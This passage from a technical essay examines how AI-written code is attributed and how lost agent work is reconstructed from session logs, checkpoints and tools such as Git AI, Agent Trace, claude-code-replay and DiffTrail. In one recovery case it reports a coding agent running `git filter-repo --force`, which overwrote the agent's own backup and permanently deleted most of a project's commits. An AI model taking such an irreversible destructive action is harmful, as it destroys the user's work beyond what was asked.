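| Renaming a file with `git mv` | Attribution doesn't follow | Still a gap |
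| Formatters | May turn AI lines into human ones | Not among the gaps it names |
| Undo and redo | May lose attribution | Not among the gaps it names |
| Edits through the shell | Example hooks cover only editing tools | Hooks cover shell calls |
| `filter-branch` and `git replace` | Not mentioned | Gaps |

A gap that is no longer listed may or may not have been fixed. The 1.0 announcement of November 2025 claimed that attribution survives copying and pasting within a project. The earlier documentation warns about copying, but it is undated and may describe a version before 1.0.

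Formatters are a problem for any method that tracks changes by line. If an agent runs a formatter through the shell, the checkpoint after the call marks every changed line as the agent's, including lines that a developer wrote and the formatter only re-indented. If the developer's editor later reformats the file, the same logic marks the agent's lines as human. Partly to deal with this, the team was replacing line-based diffs in late 2025 with operational transforms, which track insertions and deletions at positions within the text.

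The hooks on shell calls are the most important improvement for reconstruction. In the six-change session, the older hooks would have missed the formatter at step 4, and the next checkpoint would have marked the formatter's changes to `report.py` as human. The current hooks attribute those changes to the agent's session.

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to a banner in its documentation. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (13 September 2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack, reported that OpenAI had hired the founders for its Codex team to build tools that show companies what they get for the money they spend on coding agents. The founders now work for a company that sells one of the agents Git AI measures. The code is open source, so outsiders can still check how it measures them.

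### Agent Trace, a shared format

Git AI's notes use their own format. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for a common one, so that any tool could read attribution written by any other. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. A trace record has several levels:

| Level | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
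| Record | Format version, identifier, time, files | Revision (such as a Git commit), tool, extra data |
| File | Path, conversations | |
| Conversation | Line ranges | Link to the conversation, contributor, related links |
| Range | First line, last line | Content hash, a different contributor |

A contributor is human, AI, mixed or unknown. Mixed covers AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. An AI contributor can also have a model name. The unknown type lets a recorder mark a line as unexplained, whereas Git AI's checkpoints count a change as human whenever no agent reported it.

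The draft has inconsistencies and gaps. The schema accepts a format version with two numbers, such as 1.0, but the sample records have three (0.1.0), so a strict validator would reject the specification's example of a minimal valid record. That example also omits the revision, which the schema allows, so nobody can tell which version of the file the line numbers refer to. The draft defines a contribution as an addition, modification or deletion, but a range can only point to lines that exist at the recorded revision. If an agent deletes a security check and adds nothing, the record can't show the deletion.

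Cursor's specification deliberately leaves the developers of each tool to decide where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase or merge. When a script writes code, Cursor says the result should still count as the agent's. It suggests copying the files before and after the script runs and comparing them with `git diff`, but the specification doesn't require this.

Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the company behind the coding agent Devin, names Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the format's supporters. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its Technology Radar, meaning it considers the format worth examining, and saw early signs of adoption in tools such as Cline. A tool's support for the format doesn't guarantee that it writes complete records.

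### Line numbers that go out of date

Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) describes one developer's trial of a short hook script that adds a record whenever Claude Code edits a file. In one test, the agent wrote lines 1 to 6 of `greet.py`, and a person then added a function at the end, on lines 8 to 11. The recorded range still pointed to the right lines. An insertion in the middle would have made the range wrong, because the hook doesn't update earlier records.

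Session 1 created `dates.py` with five lines, so its record would have the range 1–5. By the commit, line 3 is the developer's comment and session 1's last line has moved to line 7. Applying that range to the finished file would attribute the comment to the agent and leave out the `return` statement. Git AI avoids this by calculating the ranges only at the commit, from all the checkpoints together.

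The content hash is supposed to solve the problem by letting a reader search for the text instead of the line number. This works if a block moves intact. In `dates.py`, though, session 1's five lines are no longer next to each other, so a hash of the original block matches nothing. A separate hash for each line would still match, but a common line like `return None` would also match in places where the agent never wrote it. Classmethod notes that the reference implementation, a sample program Cursor published with the specification, doesn't write content hashes.

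Git creates another problem for hooks that write a record straight after an edit. The reference implementation stores the current commit as the revision, but the edit hasn't been committed yet, so the record names the previous commit. Someone who later runs `git blame` on the line gets the new commit and finds no record under its hash. The trial used Jujutsu, a version-control system that gives a change its identifier while the work is still in progress and keeps it through rebases and amendments. Even in Jujutsu, squashing one change into another leaves the absorbed change's records pointing to a change that no longer exists.

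### Counting lines that the agent only quoted

A hook can also record the wrong size for an edit. An edit call often quotes unchanged lines so that the editing tool can find the right place. To add the check on line 6 of `dates.py`, the agent in session 2 might quote the lines above and below it and send all three as the replacement text. A hook that measures the replacement text would record three lines for session 2 when only one is new. The other two were written in session 1, but would be attributed to session 2 if the latest record takes priority.

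This error is larger for cautious agents, which quote more unchanged lines around each edit. An agent that quotes ten lines around every small correction would appear to have written most of the file, and comparisons between models would partly measure how much each one quotes.

Classmethod's hook avoids most of the problem by reading the patch that Claude Code returns after an edit and looking only at the added lines. But it records each block of the patch as a single range, from the first added line to the last. If an agent adds lines 10 and 13 in one block, the record also includes lines 11 and 12, which were already there. Storing a separate range for each unbroken run of added lines would fix this.

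Git AI's checkpoints compare the files, so they don't count lines that the agent only quoted. Like any diff, the comparison may still mark the wrong copy of a repeated line as new, for example when an agent adds a function that ends with the same line as the function above it.

### Is explicit reporting the most accurate method?

Git AI's documentation calls trying to detect AI code an "anti-pattern" and claims that marking edits explicitly gives "the most accurate attribution possible". The argument is good within limits. A hook does not have to infer authorship from the size of an insertion, as CodeWatcher does, or from similar text within five minutes, as RECAP does. If the agent changed `30` to `60`, the hook would attribute the edit to the agent even though only a character or two changed. If the developer pasted a long passage between tool calls, it would attribute the passage to the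 developer. When several prompts concern the same lines, it attributes each edit to the session that made it.

However, checkpoints, like hashes taken around each action, credit the agent with anything that somebody else saves during the call. This is unlikely to happen during an edit call, which takes a fraction of a second. But a shell call that runs a test suite may take several minutes, and a developer could easily write a new function in another file during that time. Adding hooks to shell calls therefore probably made this error more common, although it closed another gap.

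Two agents working in the same folder can cause the opposite error. Suppose agent A writes ten lines, and agent B's hook runs before A's second hook does. Under the rule in the 1.0 announcement, B's hook marks every change since the last checkpoint as human. A's second hook then has nothing new to mark, so the note attributes A's ten lines to a human.

Git AI also counts code as human when no hook reports that an agent wrote it. No hook runs when a developer pastes an answer from a chatbot in a browser or uses an agent that Git AI doesn't support. Version 1.0 supported only Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code. An early version of Git AI's *Get Started* listed Codex among the agents still to come, so Git AI would have counted lines written by Codex at that time as human work. Four Signals lists Codex and Gemini CLI among the supported agents by September 2026.

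Hooks can fail silently. In the Claude Code settings that Git AI published in late 2025, each hook command ends with `2>/dev/null || true`, which discards error messages and reports success even if the command fails. This keeps a fault in Git AI from interrupting the agent. But if the checkpoint after an edit fails, the next checkpoint marks the agent's lines as human, and if the checkpoint before an edit fails, the developer's recent work is attributed to the agent. Neither the note nor the agent's log would show the failure.

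Most of these failures make the agent's share look too small, while collisions during shell calls make it look too large. How much these errors cancel out depends on the team's habits, so one company's percentage of AI-written code may not be comparable with another's.

The documentation gives no error rate for any of this, so the accuracy claim rests on the design. In Classmethod's trial, an outside developer tested their own hook on a handful of changes, not Git AI. A proper test would need a scripted session with a known author for every line, as Basha and colleagues had for CodeWatcher. It should also cover a developer saving during a long command, a hook failing, two agents working at once, and a rebase with conflicts. I expect Git AI to do very well on ordinary edit calls and noticeably worse on these harder cases.

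### Matching committed lines to an agent's output

A vendor can also work out authorship afterwards, by comparing the lines in a commit with the lines its agent produced. According to Classmethod, Cursor does this in "AI Share of Committed Code", a dashboard for team and enterprise customers. The dashboard uses signatures of individual changed lines to calculate how much of the committed code came from AI. It works only within Cursor's own product and is separate from Agent Trace.

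How well such a method works depends on what goes into the signature. Suppose it is a hash of the line's text. When the developer renames `m` to `match` in the agent's line `return int(m.group())`, the hash no longer matches, and the line counts as human. If the agent wrote `return None` in one function and the developer types the same line in another, the developer's line counts as AI. Including the file path would prevent some false matches, but the method would then miss the agent's lines if somebody moves them to another file.

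Matching has some advantages over notes. Copied code keeps its signature, whereas copying was one of Git AI's stated gaps in 2025. Attribution also mostly survives a rebase, since the vendor can compare the new commits with the stored signatures again. A developer's edit during a long test run wouldn't be attributed to the agent unless the text happened to match.

These errors may be tolerable for a company that wants a rough estimate of how much of its code AI wrote. They matter more to someone tracing a particular line, because matching on text alone can't distinguish between two sessions that wrote the same line.

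### Line authorship and the sequence of edits

Even a perfect attribution note leaves out much of the sequence of edits. In the six-change session, Git AI's note can cover only the two changes that reach the commit, though it also records the session that produced those lines. According to the documentation, the note should also link each line to the tool call that generated it, which would show that the formatter ran before the final edit.

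Squashing commits removes more information. If a later session rewrites the check in `dates.py` and the developer squashes the commits, the new note attributes the line to that later session. Session 2 no longer appears in the record, even though the agent first identified in that session that the search might find nothing.

Git AI has far more information before the commit than after it. In the six-change session, each action would have its own checkpoint, and the diffs in `.git/ai` would cover all six changes, including those made by `sed` and the formatter. Git AI needs these checkpoints only until it writes the note. A researcher who copied that folder before every commit might be able to recover most of the edit sequence, if the diffs include the changed text and not just line numbers.

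For finished projects, the most useful part of a note is probably its link to the conversation, which supplies the shared identifier that chat logs and Git histories usually lack. Someone can trace a suspicious line to its commit, then to the session, and replay the session's tool calls to see what came before. This works only while the session log exists, and Git AI keeps those logs outside the repository, on the developer's machine or in a separate store.

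## Rebuilding lost work from everyday session logs

Developers may have a detailed history of an agent's edits even if they never installed a recorder or an attribution tool. Coding agents usually keep session logs so that users can resume a conversation or undo a change. If code disappears before anyone commits it, those logs may contain the only copy.

### What Claude Code leaves on disk

Claude Code writes each session to a file under `~/.claude/projects`, with one entry per line. According to Anthropic, anything that passes through a tool ends up there as plain text, including file contents and command output. An edit call records the old passage, its replacement and whether to replace every occurrence. A write call contains the whole new file.

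Session logs contain many entries besides user and assistant messages. In one sample of 6,477 entries, wal.sh (2026) counted 3,652 such messages and 200 file-history snapshots. Pearce, in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, concludes that the rewind feature depends on these snapshots, although the documentation doesn't describe how the feature stores them.

The log also forms a tree, because each message records its parent and a rewind starts a new branch from an earlier message. If a user rewinds both the conversation and the files after three bad edits, replaying every logged edit chronologically would keep all three. Following only the newest branch can also fail, because Claude Code lets users rewind the conversation but keep the current files. The bad edits then stay on disk even though their branch looks abandoned.

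Some recovery tools also use the logged shell commands. Under strict conditions, *csift*, which restores files from Claude Code logs, treats a heredoc or a literal `echo` as a write and the clean output of `cat` as a read. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Plugin* takes edits and writes in the main conversation from the ordinary transcript and adds a separate record for changes made by shell commands.

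Recovery programs must also handle changes in the log format, which wal.sh's *REPL-Driven Schema Archaeology* examines across 38 versions of Claude Code. Time is limited because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, though it keeps those from its desktop app regardless of age. Users can shorten this period or turn transcripts off, and they may have good reason to, because if a command prints a password, the log stores it unencrypted.

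### Whole-file writes without a before-state

Suppose a log contains a write call that gives `settings.py` these contents:

```
timeout = 60
retries = 3
```

A call that writes a whole file contains only the new version, so it looks the same whether the agent created the file, changed one number in it, or replaced 200 lines of other code. This doesn't matter for a forward replay, which overwrites the file anyway. But anyone who wants to diff the change or undo it has to find the earlier version elsewhere.

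The log that records an edit may also contain the file's contents from before the edit, if the agent had previously written the file or read all of it. Some harnesses also return a patch after an edit. Otherwise, the obvious place to look is the project's Git history. Toolpath, a tool that works with session logs, checks the last commit.

Comparing the agent's version of a file with the last commit gives the right diff only if the file hadn't changed between that commit and the agent's edit. Suppose the file contained only `timeout = 30` at the last commit. The developer then changed the number to 45 and added `retries = 3` without committing, and the agent raised the 45 to 60. The comparison would show the agent changing 30 to 60 and adding the second line, even though the developer added that line. The reconstruction would also be missing the version with 45.

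If the agent read the file just before overwriting it, the log contains the 45. So a recovery program should use the latest complete copy in the log rather than the last commit, as long as nothing changed the file between that copy and the overwrite.

### Checkpoints in four current agents

File backups can also supply the missing version. Anthropic's software kit for building agents copies a file before one of its editing tools changes it. When Claude Code discards old checkpoints, it keeps the first snapshot of each file, which its VS Code extension uses as a baseline. In a long session, the version from before the agent's first edit can therefore remain after later ones are deleted, at least until the monthly clean-up.

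Agents differ in how often they save and how much each save covers. The table compares four agents, based on Anthropic's description of Claude Code, GitHub's description of Copilot CLI, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, and Cline's *Checkpoints* for Cline, an agent that works inside the editor.

| Agent | When it saves | What it can restore | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | Files changed with its editing tools | Misses shell changes, most edits by subagents (helper agents), most outside edits, and linked files |
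| Copilot CLI | At each prompt | The whole workspace, including manual and shell changes | Needs a Git repository with a commit; can't go back to before the first prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file-editing tool runs | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Off by default |
| Cline | After every tool use, including commands | All project files | May slow down very large projects |

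If all six changes in the session came from one prompt, Claude Code and Copilot CLI would only have a checkpoint from before step 1. Assuming that shell commands don't trigger a save, Gemini CLI would have the states before steps 1, 2 and 6, but not the attempt with `strip()`. Cline would have the state after every step, much like the shadow repository in AgentLens.

Using an undo feature can destroy evidence. Rewinding Copilot CLI permanently removes all later snapshots and session history, and it deletes any files created since the snapshot, including files never added to Git. In the agent Kiro, restoring a file also discards any changes the user or a formatter made to it after the snapshot, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. Anyone who may later want to reconstruct the session should copy the project and the agent's data folder before rewinding.

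An editor's list of changes can also be incomplete. VS Code's list of pending agent edits leaves out changes made by terminal commands and scripts, so Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* tells users to look for those separately. Restoring a VS Code checkpoint doesn't undo completed terminal commands either.

### A Git history rebuilt from Claude Code logs

buildersitch, in *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, describes losing most of a project's history to a single command. The developer had asked Claude Code to remove a file from the entire Git history. The agent made a backup branch and then ran `git filter-repo`, a program for rewriting history, with the `--force` option. The command rewrote the backup along with everything else and deleted the old commits for good. Only seven of about 32 remained, and the developer had never pushed the project to GitHub.

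Guided work with the agent recovered the files in a few hours, most of them complete. The recovery combined three sources because none was enough alone. Write and edit calls left out manual changes and the side effects of shell commands. The rewind snapshots were incomplete and didn't always contain the latest version, and read results covered only files the agent had opened. Even together, the sources didn't recover the Git history or `go.mod`, which a shell command had generated.

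The developer then spent three days building claude-code-replay, which also reruns the logged shell commands, including the Git ones. Fixed rules for choosing commands failed because Claude Code often combines several operations in one line, and some of them can't work in a clean folder. The final version has Claude make the choice:

1. The program splits the commands into batches, at Git commits where possible and after 100 commands at most.
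2. With each batch, it gives Claude a list of the files that should exist by then.
3. Claude decides whether to run each command in full, in part or not at all. It has to return the command's number and hash, which lets the program catch commands that Claude has made up.
4. Claude also predicts which files the batch will create, and the program adds them to the next list.

The file lists matter because a failure can go unnoticed. If a command ends in `| tail -n 20`, which prints the last 20 lines of output, the shell may report success even though the command before the pipe failed. The missing file then causes no error until `git add` can't find it.

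To check the tool, the developer ran it three times on each of three projects whose full history still existed. Eight of the nine runs produced byte-identical files and the same commit hashes, provided the author details and time zone matched. The ninth run exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. Matching hashes are much better evidence than matching final files, because a commit's hash depends on its files, message, author, times and the commit before it. They confirm every committed version and the order of the commits, but not the versions that existed between commits.

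The lost project couldn't be checked this way because its original commits were gone. The tool works only if Claude Code created the whole project. An earlier version succeeded once and then failed on projects with generated code or files written by hand. All three test projects belonged to the developer, who may have used them to improve the tool, so the result of eight out of nine is weak evidence of how it would do on other people's projects.

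### Three uncommitted sessions replayed

The blog Unratified describes a project in which nobody had committed anything after about ten hours of work in three Claude Code sessions. The files were on disk, and the edits were recorded in a 7.5 MB log. A script extracted the write and edit calls from each session, applied them in chronological order to an empty folder, and made one commit per session, dated when that session ended.

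The replay could recover text files that the agent had written or edited with its tools. It couldn't recover manual edits or `calibration.json`, a file that a training run had generated and that Git ignored. The project also included a small language model with 260 MB of trained weights. The log contained its training code, but the only copy of the weights was on a production server.

To measure the remaining difference, the project compared the replayed files with the files on disk. The original score counted every missing file as an error, which overstated the error for session 1 because the files on disk also included everything from sessions 2 and 3. The project therefore split the score in two. Content drift counts files that exist in both versions but have different contents, while full-tree drift also counts missing files. Important files have more weight.

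Suppose the reference has ten files of equal weight and the replay produces four of them, one with the wrong text. Content drift counts one error, while full-tree drift counts seven because it includes the six missing files. Content drift therefore resembles accuracy and does not measure completeness.

The score for session 1 is still unfair after the split. If session 1 created a file and session 3 rewrote it, a perfect replay of session 1 would differ from the reference. Only the result after all three sessions can be compared with the files on disk, and manual edits and later clean-up affect even that comparison.

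The post gives no drift score, so readers can't tell how close the replay came. An AI agent wrote part of the post, and an editorial note warns that the same agent reviewed it and may have rated it too highly. The post is useful mainly for its list of what was missing and its description of the mistake in the original score.

The project also tried a recovery without replay. A fresh Claude Code session on another machine rebuilt the project from the documentation and then continued the work. Such a rebuild can at best match the purpose of the lost code, and it can't recover the discarded versions or the order of the edits.

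In a third case, Willison (2026) lost a prototype in a temporary folder when his computer crashed, and found the code in his Claude Code logs. He reports that the agent could extract the code and rebuild the feature, but doesn't mention comparing the rebuilt version with the original, which no longer existed.

These accounts show that everyday logs can be enough to recover lost work, but not how often, because developers have less reason to write about failed recoveries. All three cases involve Claude Code. Recovery may be harder with agents whose logs contain less, such as Codex, whose logs minspect can import but not use to undo changes.

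### DiffTrail's labels for replayed and inferred files

In any of these recoveries, a model may have had to fill gaps, and the finished files wouldn't show where. *DiffTrail*, a tool by rishaandesai that rebuilds missing Git history, records where this happens. It collects commits, uncommitted diffs, patches, tool calls, test output and matching Codex sessions. Then it replays the changes it can reproduce exactly and asks Codex to work out only the rest.

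DiffTrail gives each rebuilt file one of three labels:

- *Exact* means that the original bytes survived somewhere.
- *Reconstructed* means that the bytes follow from verified evidence.
- *Inferred* means that a model's judgement affected the result.

In the six-change session, the formatted `report.py` would be exact because the commit contains it. Version B of `parse.py` would be reconstructed from the base version and the logged edit. Version D, the file after the `sed` command, would presumably be inferred if a model had to work out what the command did.

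An invented intermediate version can still pass a check of the final state. If it isn't labeled as invented, someone tracing a bug could blame the agent for code it never wrote.

DiffTrail puts its commits on a separate branch and stores the evidence for them in Git notes, which its `explain` command displays. Unlike claude-code-replay, it doesn't run an old command just because it appears in a log. This is safer, since the log may contain the command that destroyed the project, but it probably leaves the model more to infer.

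The labels apply to whole files, so a file with one guessed line gets the same label as a file that Codex wrote from scratch. The documentation for version 0.1.1 gives no error rate for the rebuilt files or the labels. A developer could measure both by hiding the history of an intact project, as buildersitch did, and checking whether the files labelled exact or reconstructed match the originals. An ordinary clone doesn't include Git notes, so a colleague who fetches only the rebuilt branch could miss the detailed evidence behind an inferred file.
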